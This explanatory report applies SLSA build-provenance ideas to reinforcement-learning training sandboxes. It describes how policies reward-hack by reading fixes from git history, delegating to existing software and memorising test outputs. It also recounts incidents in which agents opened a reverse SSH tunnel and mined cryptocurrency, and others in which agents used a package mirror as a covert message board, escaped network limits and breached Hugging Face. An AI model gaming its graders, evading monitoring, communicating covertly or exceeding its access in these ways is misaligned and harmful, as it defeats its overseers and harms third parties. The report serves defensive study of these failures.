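The statement contains no SLSA level. The verifier keeps its own list of builders, with each builder's signing identity and the highest level the verifier trusts it to meet. SLSA's sample list includes a builder that claims level 3 but that the verifier trusts only to level 2. Somebody therefore has to judge the platform's level by examining how the platform works.

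The checks are designed to stop an attacker who can start builds and upload packages but cannot change the official source. Such an attacker might copy the repository, add malware and build the copy on the proper platform. The provenance would be genuine but would list the copy as the source, so the verifier would reject the package. This works only if the verifier has an expected repository to compare against. The producer or the package registry may supply it, or the verifier may accept the first version it receives and raise an alert when a later version comes from a different repository.

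SLSA also warns against listing a build's commands among the external parameters. If the commands change with every build, a verifier has no fixed value to check them against. SLSA recommends keeping the commands in a file in the repository, so that the verifier needs to check only the repository.

SLSA's documents don't cover training episodes, but this advice suggests how to describe one. A provenance statement could list the task definition, image and grader as its parameters, because these have expected values, unlike the policy's commands. The commands could go in a separate log, for which SLSA has a "byproducts" field.

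### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, within about six minutes. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a security advisory in a public vulnerability database, explains that the attackers combined three known classes of flaw. A badly configured workflow ran an outsider's code with the project's privileges. That code poisoned a build cache, which the release workflow later used. Code from the cache then extracted the release workflow's identity token from the build machine's memory. The token let the attackers publish as TanStack without altering the release workflow.

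The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. It stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys, then published infected versions of other packages the victim maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Build jobs pinned to earlier versions would not have installed it, and the advisory included instructions to go back to versions published before the attack.

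None of the three weaknesses was new. The advisory cites a May 2024 article about poisoning GitHub's build caches, and notes that the attackers extracted the token with a method copied from a March 2025 incident.

The malicious packages came with provenance signed through Sigstore. The provenance correctly listed a GitHub-hosted machine as the builder, TanStack's official repository as the source, and the release workflow on the main branch as the process. A verifier making the checks in the table above would therefore have accepted the packages.

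The provenance contained no sign of the poisoned cache. SLSA's format leaves out a build's communication with its caches, on the assumption that a trusted platform keeps them safe. It also has no field for whether a run succeeded. Both workflow runs that published malware failed because a test step detected a problem, but the attackers' code had already used the token.

Kurmi (2026), at the build-security company StepSecurity, reported on the day of the attack that the packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance, and several other reports gave the same level. SLSA (2026) replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. The provenance that npm generates meets only Level 2, which does not require isolation between builds. At TanStack, one workflow run could poison a cache used by another, and the build steps could reach the identity needed for signing. Level 3 forbids both.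 Projects on GitHub can reach Level 3 by running the build in a shared workflow written by someone else, but they must then trust whoever controls that workflow.

SLSA's broader reply was that provenance shows how a build ran and was never meant to guarantee that the contents are safe. This is fair, since the specification explicitly excludes code quality, malicious producers, and the trustworthiness of dependencies. But it also means that a higher level would not have solved everything. The configuration error that let the attackers in is outside SLSA's scope. And if attackers control the code that runs inside a trusted builder, on the expected branch, even a level 3 platform will issue provenance that passes every check.

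A second attack, three weeks later, was closer to that situation. According to Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group, attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account on or before 1 June and used it to add unreviewed malicious commits to several repositories. They then started the normal build workflows, which published at least 32 packages with valid provenance. Isolating the builds would not have helped, because the malware was already in the source. Source Track records might have helped, because they include whether a change was reviewed. The commits were also detached from the projects' main history, so a verifier that required a commit from the main branch should have rejected the packages.

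For TanStack, SLSA suggests two measures that do not depend on the original platform being sound. An alert whenever a failed run publishes a package would have revealed the attack within minutes. Independent rebuilders would not have shared the poisoned cache, so their builds of reproducible packages would have differed from the published ones. Debian's developers began working towards this second measure in 2013, and SLSA no longer requires it.

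### Requirements for a workload that learns

SLSA's isolation rules suit reinforcement learning well because they assume that attackers can run any code inside their own builds. Keeping signing keys away from the sandbox, starting each episode in a new environment and having the control plane write the record are sound whether or not the workload learns. The cache rule may be even more important in training than in software builds. If an episode could write to a shared cache, the policy might leave an altered tool or a solution there, and later episodes would earn rewards for using it.

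Other requirements rely on the good behaviour of whoever wrote the build. Level 2's protection against tampering is meant to deter people who fear dismissal or prosecution, so it would not deter a policy, which faces neither. Version 0.1's network block was meant for teams that might download something carelessly. Level 3 lets a build contact outside machines on the assumption that the build's author had a good reason. In training, rewards could teach a policy to misuse such a connection, so a training sandbox needs a stronger network block than any version of SLSA has required.

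The exception for self-reported output doesn't apply to reinforcement learning either. Reporting a false digest doesn't benefit a build, because the digest only identifies a file. But a reward measures how well the policy did, so if the policy could report its own reward, training would reinforce reporting a high one. Sandman limits this risk by grading in a second sandbox.

Reproducibility remains useful for the parts of training that don't involve the policy's choices. Two teams can build the same task image and compare digests, or run a deterministic grader twice on the same files.

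Even SLSA's isolation rules need a different standard of proof for reinforcement learning. SLSA describes defeating level 3 protections as requiring an exploit "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries", and gives an annual penetration test, in which people try to break in, as an example of how a small team might assess its platform. Between two such tests, a model in a large training run makes millions of attempts at its tasks. In one episode, it could find by chance an isolation flaw that human testers missed. If exploiting the flaw earned a reward, the exploit could become common within the same run, long before the next annual test.

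## Building training environments from fixed inputs, 2024 to 2026

SLSA's levels describe how a platform should run a build, but the build's author chooses the inputs. In training, developers choose the inputs when they make a task image. Between 2024 and 2026, they discovered that many of these images contained the answers to the tasks.

Most coding tasks start from a bug that an open-source project has already fixed. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, established the method. It copies a project's repository into a container, sets the files back to the commit before the fix, and grades an agent with tests that the project added along with the fix. SWE-Gym applied the method to training in 2024. Building tasks this way takes little work because the project's developers have already written the issue, the solution and the tests. But because a correct solution exists before the agent starts,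 the people who build the environment have to prevent the agent from accessing it.

### Answers left in the image

Git, the system that tracks changes in these repositories, saves each version of a project as a commit. Setting the files back to an old commit leaves the later commits in the repository, including the one with the fix, and an agent can search them without a network connection. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the original set-up for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, reset the files but removed none of the history.

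After researchers reported the problem in 2025, SWE-bench's maintainers removed later commits from their images. Jain writes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had downloaded its images before this change, so its copies still contained the fixes.

The AI company Poolside noticed the leak when a model in training raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, by 20% over one weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it in first place, ahead of much larger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that they grew suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. They found that the agent was taking reference solutions from the git history.

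Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, measured how fast a policy learns to look up answers in the git history. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model without removing that history. At step 10, about 5% of episodes ran a git command that reached past the task's commit, and by step 200, 99% did. The behaviour added 0.30 to mean reward. Liu and colleagues point out that developers can correct an inflated benchmark score by repairing the test set-up, but must retrain a policy that has learned to look up answers.

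The broadest audit comes from the company General Reasoning. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model on 147 environments, some their own and some public, and inspected tens of thousands of episodes every one to three days. They made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many fixes repaired crashes or wrong grades, while others removed ways to cheat. Sixty environments had revealed grading information to the model, such as the correct answer, the grading criteria or the names of hidden tests. This information usually appeared in text the environment returned, including feedback, metadata and error messages. In 14 environments, the model could recover a solution from stored files, git history or the network. Zarov and colleagues first found many of these flaws by reading episodes, after code review had missed them.

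Adams and colleagues describe further cases, as does *Ouroboros* (2026), a paper on a coding agent that helps develop itself. The table combines these cases with General Reasoning's.

| Dataset | How the answer became available |
|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, OpenSWE | The repository held its full history, including the fix |
| MiMo coding tasks | In 519 of 2,698 tasks, the solution was on the main branch |
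| SWE-smith | The bug was an uncommitted change, so git still held the correct code |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Feedback on failed attempts named every hidden test |
| SWE-bench Pro | Images held later commits, and task identifiers revealed which commit had the fix |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The maintainers had removed other branches but left tags that could lead to the fix |

The MiMo tasks come from the Chinese company Xiaomi. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes several rounds in which an agent searched Xiaomi's training environments for ways to cheat and the developers fixed what it found. In the final training run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of episodes, though this figure counts only the cheating that Xiaomi's checks detected. A fifth of the published tasks, which may differ from the ones Xiaomi trained on, still contained a solution that a simple check of the repository's branches would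 have found.

### Removing the later history

Liu and colleagues prune the repository while preparing each container:

1. They detach the working copy from its branch, so that deleting the branch does not break it.
2. They delete every branch and tag.
3. They remove the addresses of other copies of the repository.
4. They empty git's log of where its branches used to point.
5. They run git's garbage collector, which deletes commits that no name leads to.

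This works because a commit records the versions before it but not the ones after it, so once the names are gone, the fix can't be reached from the task's commit.

Any of these steps can fail without stopping the episode, because Liu and colleagues did not want a slow clean-up to end it. In an earlier run the pruning never happened, and they noticed only after 240 training steps. They now check that no branches, tags or outside addresses remain. This is better than trusting the commands, but it does not confirm that the fifth step, garbage collection, worked. If it fails, the later commits stay in the database without names, and a persistent agent might still find them.

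Cursor and the Center for AI Safety avoid the problem by giving the agent a new repository with a single commit. This is simpler, but the agent loses the earlier history, which human developers often consult. Some packages take their version number from a git tag and may build incorrectly without one. *IQuest-Q1* describes a compromise that keeps the history up to the task's commit for bug-fixing tasks and removes it from other tasks that do not need it.

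SWE-smith made tasks by inserting bugs into working code, and the correct code was in the task's own commit. The broken version has to become the first commit of a new repository, because deleting later commits would not remove the correct code.

Some graders need the original history. The Center for AI Safety moves it to a hidden folder in the same image and restores it when the tests run. An agent that can read the whole disk could still find that folder, so storing the history outside the sandbox is safer.

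### Keeping tests and reference solutions outside

Zarov and colleagues assume that the policy will use anything the environment makes available. Their policy has administrator rights in the sandbox and can rewrite almost any file there, so they keep reference answers on a separate server and add hidden tests to the sandbox only when the policy submits its work. Several environments that had stored the tests where the policy could read them now copy them into a randomly named folder at submission and delete them after grading. The feedback contains only scores, counts and whether the answer was correct.

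Adding tests late does not help if the policy has altered the tools that run them. Sandman handles this by applying the patch in a second sandbox. It can also reuse grading sandboxes to save time, and Yan and colleagues tested how safe that is. They graded 787 patches in reused sandboxes, some containing leftovers they had planted. When they cleaned up with git's reset commands, 64 grades were wrong, including all 60 that followed deliberate tampering. When Sandman also compared installed packages, system files and running processes with a record from the start, no grades were wrong. The comparison covers only what Sandman recorded, so a new sandbox remains the default.

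### Fixing images and packages

The second sandbox must start from the same image as the first, so Amazon's team pinned images by digest. When an image is requested by tag, the team's cluster checks for a newer version. This lets security updates through but can also change the files between an attempt and its grading. The drawback of a digest is that someone has to update it when an image contains a vulnerability.

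Package versions inside the image also need to be pinned. A recipe that installs the newest version of each library can produce a different image every month. Developers can prevent this with a lock file that lists exact versions and hashes. Python's package installer, pip, can then reject any download whose hash does not match.

Pinning a package by hash keeps it the same but doesn't ensure that it suits the task. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. The task's image was newer than the fix for the bug, and its installed copy of jq already included that fix. Pinning the image by digest would have preserved this mistake. When the agent couldn't reproduce the bug with the installed copy, it inferred that a solution existed and began searching for it instead of working one out.

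The developer also needs to use only package versions that existed when the bug was still open. The Python tool uv can ignore packages published after a chosen day, and Debian keeps dated copies of its package archive. A cut-off date also excludes later releases of the project the agent is supposed to repair.

### A controlled build for programs written from scratch

Fixed inputs are harder to enforce when the policy writes a whole program. Some of General Reasoning's tasks ask for a database, a compiler or a similar system in a particular programming language, and the grader tests the finished program. Policies earned rewards by passing the work to existing software. The first case that Zarov and colleagues found was a server for the Redis database, supposedly written in Rust, that started another server written in Python, which was possible because the image still contained a Python interpreter.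 The grader was supposed to prevent this by running the program in a restricted mode, but the restriction had never worked, and the grader had continued without it.

Zarov and colleagues found similar delegation in 15 environments. In one, the policy copied a library from the Go language's own installation into its source code under a new name. They concluded that a grader cannot establish who wrote a program by watching it run, so they now check the source and the build. For Rust the process works as follows:

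1. The image build fails if any Python executable remains on the disk. The check reads each file's header, so renaming the file does not hide it.
2. The environment records a fingerprint of the Rust compiler and its tools at the start, and compares it before every build.
3. The compiler rejects "unsafe" code, which bypasses Rust's usual protections, and the source cannot switch this rule off.
4. The program may use only its own packages and a set of approved, fingerprinted ones. None of them may run code during the build or link to outside libraries.
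5. The build runs offline, with new build and cache folders and without the policy's environment variables.
6. A check reads the compiler's record of what it linked, and allows only newly built files, the compiler's own libraries and a fixed list of system libraries.
7. A last check rejects a finished program that imports functions for starting other programs.

The third step supports the others, because unsafe code could start another program in a way that the last check would miss.

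This is close to a hermetic build, which uses only declared inputs and has no network access. SLSA 0.1 called for hermetic builds so that others could trust the list of dependencies. General Reasoning needs one because the policy writes the source code and benefits from hiding a dependency.

The build has the weakness that Thompson described, because it runs in the policy's sandbox, where the policy could replace the compiler or the tools that inspect it. Replacing one tool would change the fingerprint, but replacing several in a coordinated way might not. Zarov and colleagues have not seen this happen, and an outside log of every command would contain evidence of it. They rejected building on the server that holds the reference answers, because the policy's code would then run beside them. They also rejected a separate grading sandbox as a complete solution, since it limits what a program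 can do but not what the program contains. Building in a new sandbox, combined with the seven steps, would remove most of the risk of an altered compiler, because only the source code would move into the new sandbox.

A controlled build does not detect stored answers in the source. In one task the policy had to write a C compiler, and the sandbox contained both the public test programs and gcc, an existing compiler. To catch memorized answers, the grader renamed variables and changed the spacing in the test programs. One policy ran gcc on the public programs and stored the results in a table whose lookups ignored such changes. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best legitimate compiler. Zarov and colleagues consider newly generated test programs the only complete remedy, which means the tests have to change every time even though the build needs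 fixed inputs.

### The effect of sealing history and network

In June 2026 Cursor reported how much these leaks raise scores. Its stricter set-up replaced the git history with a single commit and blocked the network, except for a proxy to approved package registries. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

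Jain also had a model read 731 Opus 4.8 transcripts without showing it which attempts had passed. It judged that 57% had found the fix on the public web and 9% in the git history. Among successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix. Cursor closed both routes at once, so the drop in scores does not show how much each contributed. Some of the drop may also come from attempts that needed the network for legitimate reasons.

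If 63% of the successes came from retrieval, they accounted for about 55 of the 87 points, but the score fell by only 14. Opus could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the answer. This is reassuring for a benchmark, but in training the policy would have received the same reward for looking up an answer as for working it out, and would have learned to look it up.

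Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller test, with 60 attempts by the model Qwen3.8-27B in each set-up. With the git history and network open, it solved 39 tasks, 19 of them by cheating. With both closed, it solved 30, and an audit found no cheating. The cheating routes differed from those at Cursor. In 17 of the 19 cases the model found the fix in the git history, and in only 7 did it use the network. Closing one route is unlikely to be enough, because agents without access to the history often fetch the fix over the network.

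Leaks can also change which of two systems appears better. *Ouroboros* compares two coding agents on SWE-bench Pro. When it excludes every task on which either agent had accessed the reference solution, the agents' ranking reverses.

### Correct solutions that fail in a closed environment

Closing an environment can also make a correct solution fail, as with the 11 reference patches that Sandman graded differently when it blocked the network. Yan and colleagues found these by testing the 500 patches in SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked part of SWE-bench. They varied eight conditions, including network access, memory, processor limits, user account and time zone, and graded each patch twice in each of 16 combinations. Processor limits changed the grade for another 4 patches, for a total of 15. In SWE-Gym, grades depended on the conditions for 115 of 2,401 tasks, nearly 5%.

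Liu and colleagues excluded 17 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They could not grade nine of them offline because some of the tests sent data to a public test website and others checked live links. The other eight tasks had different defects.

Stricter limits affect more tasks. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 89 command-line tasks with restricted network access, a mostly read-only disk and no administrator rights. The original reference solution still worked for 50 tasks, another 32 needed a new solution, and 7 became impossible. The test applied all three restrictions together, so it cannot show how many failures came from the network restriction alone.

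If blocking the network makes every attempt at a task fail, GRPO learns nothing from the group, which only wastes computing time. Failures that depend on how the policy solved the task do more harm. For example, if a correct patch fails because it needs more memory, it earns less than other attempts in its group, and training discourages that approach. Zarov and colleagues make the same point about crashes that an environment reports as a score of zero. Sandman retries failures that it identifies as its own, and draws a new attempt if there is still no verdict. *One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of training at Alibaba, also separates timeouts and broken environments from other results.

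Sandman now runs a preflight check on each task before training. It grades the reference patch and an empty patch twice each under the training run's conditions. The reference patch must pass, and the empty patch must fail. If the reference patch fails, the environment is broken or too restricted. If the empty patch passes, the tests do not detect the bug. The check takes about 4 to 8 minutes of sandbox time per task.

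The check rejected two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, both based on the web framework Django, because an empty patch passed their tests. One of Amazon's earlier campaigns had trained on both tasks without the check. Yan and colleagues applied better tests to the successful patches from those two tasks and found that about a fifth were wrong. This affected 0.31% to 0.37% of the campaign's rewards.

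An empty patch is the easiest wrong answer to reject, so a task can pass the check and still reward a more plausible wrong patch. Liu and colleagues started with 21,099 public tasks, of which 17,861 passed a similar check. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches, and such a patch earned full reward on 5,351 of those tasks. They strengthened most of the weak tests and trained two models on the same tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new. The model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other reached no more than 55.5% in 350 steps. Adding a few plausible wrong patches to a preflight check would make it slower, but it would catch many more bad tasks.

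### Environments built by agents

Preparing each environment by hand takes too long at the scale of current training. In one week, DSec's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 task workspaces, the layers that hold a task's code and dependencies. DeepSeek therefore has agents build the environments. An agent works in an ordinary sandbox until the task runs, then saves its disk changes as a snapshot. DSec can start new sandboxes from that snapshot without a separate image build.

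The builder's sandbox may contain reference answers. Huang and colleagues explain that DeepSeek uses separate accounts for builders and for the agents that later attempt the tasks, and removes leftover data before saving the snapshot. An internal system also checks the quality of the finished environments. These precautions are necessary because agents on DSec have searched the platform's files and logs for leftover answers.

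Sandboxes created from a snapshot start with the same files that the builder tested, whereas a recipe with loosely specified packages may produce different files a month later. A recipe does not guarantee a clean image either. SWE-Gym's scripts, for example, worked as written and copied whole repositories into its images.

A snapshot preserves the result of the builder's work but not the steps that produced it. A reviewer can read a recipe in a few minutes, while a disk may contain thousands of changed files. Cleaning a snapshot also removes only what someone thought to look for. If a package turns out to contain a backdoor, as xz did, a developer with a recipe can change one line and rebuild. Without a recipe, the developer has to repair the disk or ask an agent to repeat the work, and the agent may make different choices. A builder that tolerates weak tests could also pass that weakness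 on to the models trained on its tasks, including the next builder.

Developers could combine the two methods. An agent could interactively work out how to set up a task, then write a recipe with fixed digests, hashes and dates. The platform would build the image from that recipe in a clean sandbox, run the preflight check and discard the agent's disk. This would add one build and a few minutes of grading per task. The combined method would suit ordinary code repositories best. For a task that depends on the state of a running desktop application, a cleaned snapshot may be the only practical choice.

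## Training runs that broke through their network limits, 2025 to 2026

Closing a sandbox's network keeps the policy from looking up answers only if the policy can't bypass the restriction. Two developers have reported training runs in which agents bypassed their network limits. At Alibaba, an agent opened a connection from a training server to an outside machine and diverted GPUs to mining cryptocurrency. At OpenAI, agents in training used an internal package mirror to exchange messages and reach the internet. One model from those runs later led an attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

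### ROME at Alibaba

Alibaba's agent, ROME, writes code and works at a command line. A joint team at the company built it on a Qwen3 model and trained it on more than a million trajectories. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, also describes ROCK, the platform that runs the sandboxes. ROCK can run tens of thousands of environments at once, and its proxy controls each sandbox's outgoing connections under a separate egress policy. In its account of the incident, the team does not say whether these policies were already in force at the time.

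The first warning came from outside the training system, when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. Some were attempts to reach internal network resources, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected either misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder.

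But the violations kept coming back at irregular intervals, in several runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with the training system's records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs of those episodes contained the commands that had caused it. The team needed both records because a firewall alert identifies only a server, which may be running many sandboxes, and the training logs held too many commands to read without knowing where to look.

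In the most serious case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop such a tunnel, because it starts as an outgoing connection. Whoever controls the far end can then use it to get into the machine. The team also found that the agent had used GPU capacity for cryptocurrency mining, which took computing power away from training, raised costs and exposed the company to legal trouble.

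No task prompt had asked for a tunnel or mining, and no task required either. The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. The events are well supported, but this explanation is less certain. Mining doesn't make a test pass, so an ordinary grader would not have rewarded it directly. The team doesn't report how many episodes occurred or compare the model with its version before reinforcement learning. The logs show that the model issued the commands, but not where it got the idea, which could have come from its earlier training or from text in a task's files.

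The changes the team describes are to the training data. They searched the logs of the whole dataset for unsafe behaviour and sorted it into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of limits people had set, and behaviour that was deceptive or hard to audit. They then collected, bought and generated scenarios of each kind. An automated system planted some of these in ordinary tasks through the prompt, repository files or tool descriptions. In one example, a code-editing task tempts the agent to change protected system files because that would be quicker. The team produced a safe solution to each task and used these in later training.

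Training of this sort may make a policy less likely to open a tunnel, but it can't prevent one. A network rule that denies outgoing connections by default can prevent tunnels if it has no exceptions that the policy can use, but OpenAI's sandboxes had an exception.

### OpenAI's sandboxes and their package mirror

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published on 26 August 2026, says that training and evaluation used the same container service. An evaluation measures what a model can do and, unlike training, does not change its weights. In both, an agent is one copy of a model working on one task.

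Each container gave its agent a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container, with rules that varied by task. Some tasks allowed no internet access, while others let the agent view web content through a service called WebCache, which applied central controls. The containers got packages from internal mirrors, including Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines.

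Many companies protect their build machines in the same way, and for good reason. A mirror reduces direct contact with the outside and keeps working when a public package index fails. But many of OpenAI's workloads shared a credential for the mirror, the mirror did not keep its users apart, and the permissions needed to install a package also allowed an agent to leave a message. METR's outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that an agent could see which packages other agents were fetching.

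### May and June 2026, mainly in training

The earliest file that OpenAI knows an agent wrote to the mirror for its own purposes dates from 20 April. The events that OpenAI explains in detail begin on 8 May. The training run involved started on 7 May, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), programmer Simon Willison's summary of a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

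On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet, but the task referred to several Google Drive files that the agent could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to reach the files by attacking the mirror, one of the few services it could contact. The attack failed, but during it the agent wrote a file to the mirror.

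On 12 May an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that was also out of reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in the mirror: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and began to write their own. The shared credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files, so they did not need to exploit a flaw.

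Another agent in the same experiment needed the same protein file on 13 May, and this one could use WebCache. After several searches failed, it guessed that the exercise had come from Hugging Face. It then tried to get the file with a Hugging Face user's access token that was already publicly exposed.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the mirror using server-side request forgery, a class of flaw that lets someone make a server fetch addresses they should not be able to reach. Information on the message board helped them. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload used WebCache and publicly exposed tokens to set up their own relay on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has found no evidence that this relay was connected to the July attack.

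Around this time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. The people who later led the response to the July outage did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

According to Willison, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, with access to the mirror and to the messages earlier models had left there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, calls the model that drove the attack Internal Model 1. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and its training was meant to improve persistence and collaboration between agents. OpenAI did not intend to release Internal Model 1.

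The message board, the route out through the mirror and the use of exposed Hugging Face credentials had all appeared by the end of May, six weeks before the attack.

### 26 June to 21 July 2026, in evaluation

The rest of the incident took place during evaluations, mostly ExploitGym tasks. In an ExploitGym task, the agent must exploit a particular software flaw and prove it by retrieving a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI ran these evaluations without the safeguards in its products because it wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities.

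On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw in the mirror to gain administrator access. They created accounts that would let them return, and within three days they could run their own commands on the mirror.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this alert and the observations in May among several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The company accepts that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

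The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the mirror. The table gives the main events from then on.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | The mirror stops responding under heavy traffic from agents |
| 5 July | Responders find unauthorized accounts and code on the mirror, take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 6 July | OpenAI starts a rebuilt mirror, and the first attempts to reach outside addresses through it fail |
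| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board on the rebuilt mirror |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity leads OpenAI to the agents |
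| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, which erased the message board. It also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions, limited the requests that agents could make, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Agents reached the internet again after the rebuilt mirror had been running for 47 hours. Later that day they had a new message board, which stored messages in folder names instead of in files.

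On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent went through the mirror instead.

Once they had internet access, the agents looked for material related to their tasks and concluded that Hugging Face might have some. They used exposed credentials and unknown flaws in the servers that process uploaded datasets to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access in several clusters.

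OpenAI discovered the agents because they also attacked its own systems. By 19 July they had administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. The alert that day concerned accounts connected with the mirror. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Until then, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about the break-in only as a possibly affected customer.

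### What the training had rewarded

After the attack, OpenAI used models to search the records of millions of training and evaluation episodes, including the agents' written reasoning. In one of the training runs that contributed to Internal Model 1, agents probed the infrastructure around their tasks increasingly often as the run went on. They did this particularly when a tool or connection they expected was missing or not working.

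Some of these episodes earned reward. In one task, the policy had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw in the testing set-up, copied the original library into its answer and received a positive reward. In another, it had to publish a post on a local copy of a social media site with a specified update time, which the site did not let it set. The policy discovered that its browser had administrator rights, took control of the machine and changed the time. Both graders checked only the result, not how the policy achieved it, so training reinforced the break-in along with the answer.

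The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed about the same during the run, but serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training in which agents had an official tool for working together and benefited from using it.

Impossible tasks make this problem worse under an algorithm such as GRPO, because no honest attempt can succeed and compete with one that gets around the limits. OpenAI does not say which algorithm it used, but it reports that broken tasks are hard to avoid at the scale of its training runs.

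None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the July evaluations. This is some evidence that hard tasks led agents to the board, though difficulty may not be the only reason. Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to find the board, and agents keep working for longer when they haven't solved their task. Either way, fewer agents would probably have gone to the mirror if the evaluation had included fewer of these tasks.

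How much the earlier rewards contributed is less clear. OpenAI says only that reinforcement "may have contributed" to the behaviour in July, and it has not published a comparison with a similar model trained without those rewards. Small experiments by Deng and colleagues make a contribution plausible, since their policies also learned to use loopholes that earned reward. The case is weaker for ROME because nobody has reported that tunnelling or mining earned any reward.

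### Causes besides the network

OpenAI blames the models' behaviour and missing safeguards as well as the network design. It identifies four patterns of misaligned behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents. The evaluations ran without the system prompts and reviewing models that OpenAI uses in its products, and without the monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual prompt and surrounding software cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after it knew what the agents had done.

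METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, knowing that it was outside their task. The researchers think the attack's main aim was to learn how to fool ExploitGym's scorer, whereas OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. The researchers did not examine the earlier training runs, and they relied heavily on analysis by AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

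### A dependency server that every job can write to

The mirror had the same role as the server that supplies a software build's dependencies, though OpenAI does not compare its sandboxes with a build. Build engineers usually worry that such a server might send a job something harmful, such as a malicious package. In this case, what the jobs could send to the server also caused trouble.

SLSA's third build level requires that concurrent builds cannot influence each other. OpenAI isolated its containers from one another but connected them all to a service where any of them could leave a file. A separate credential for each sandbox would have made it easier to see which agent had written what, and to cut off one agent without disturbing the rest. The agents could still have communicated, because the second message board needed no credential.

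Removing the obvious write permission is not enough either. A mirror that fetches packages on demand changes whenever a user requests one it hasn't stored. If other users can list what the mirror has stored, an agent can send them a message by requesting a package with an invented name. METR also found agents communicating this way.

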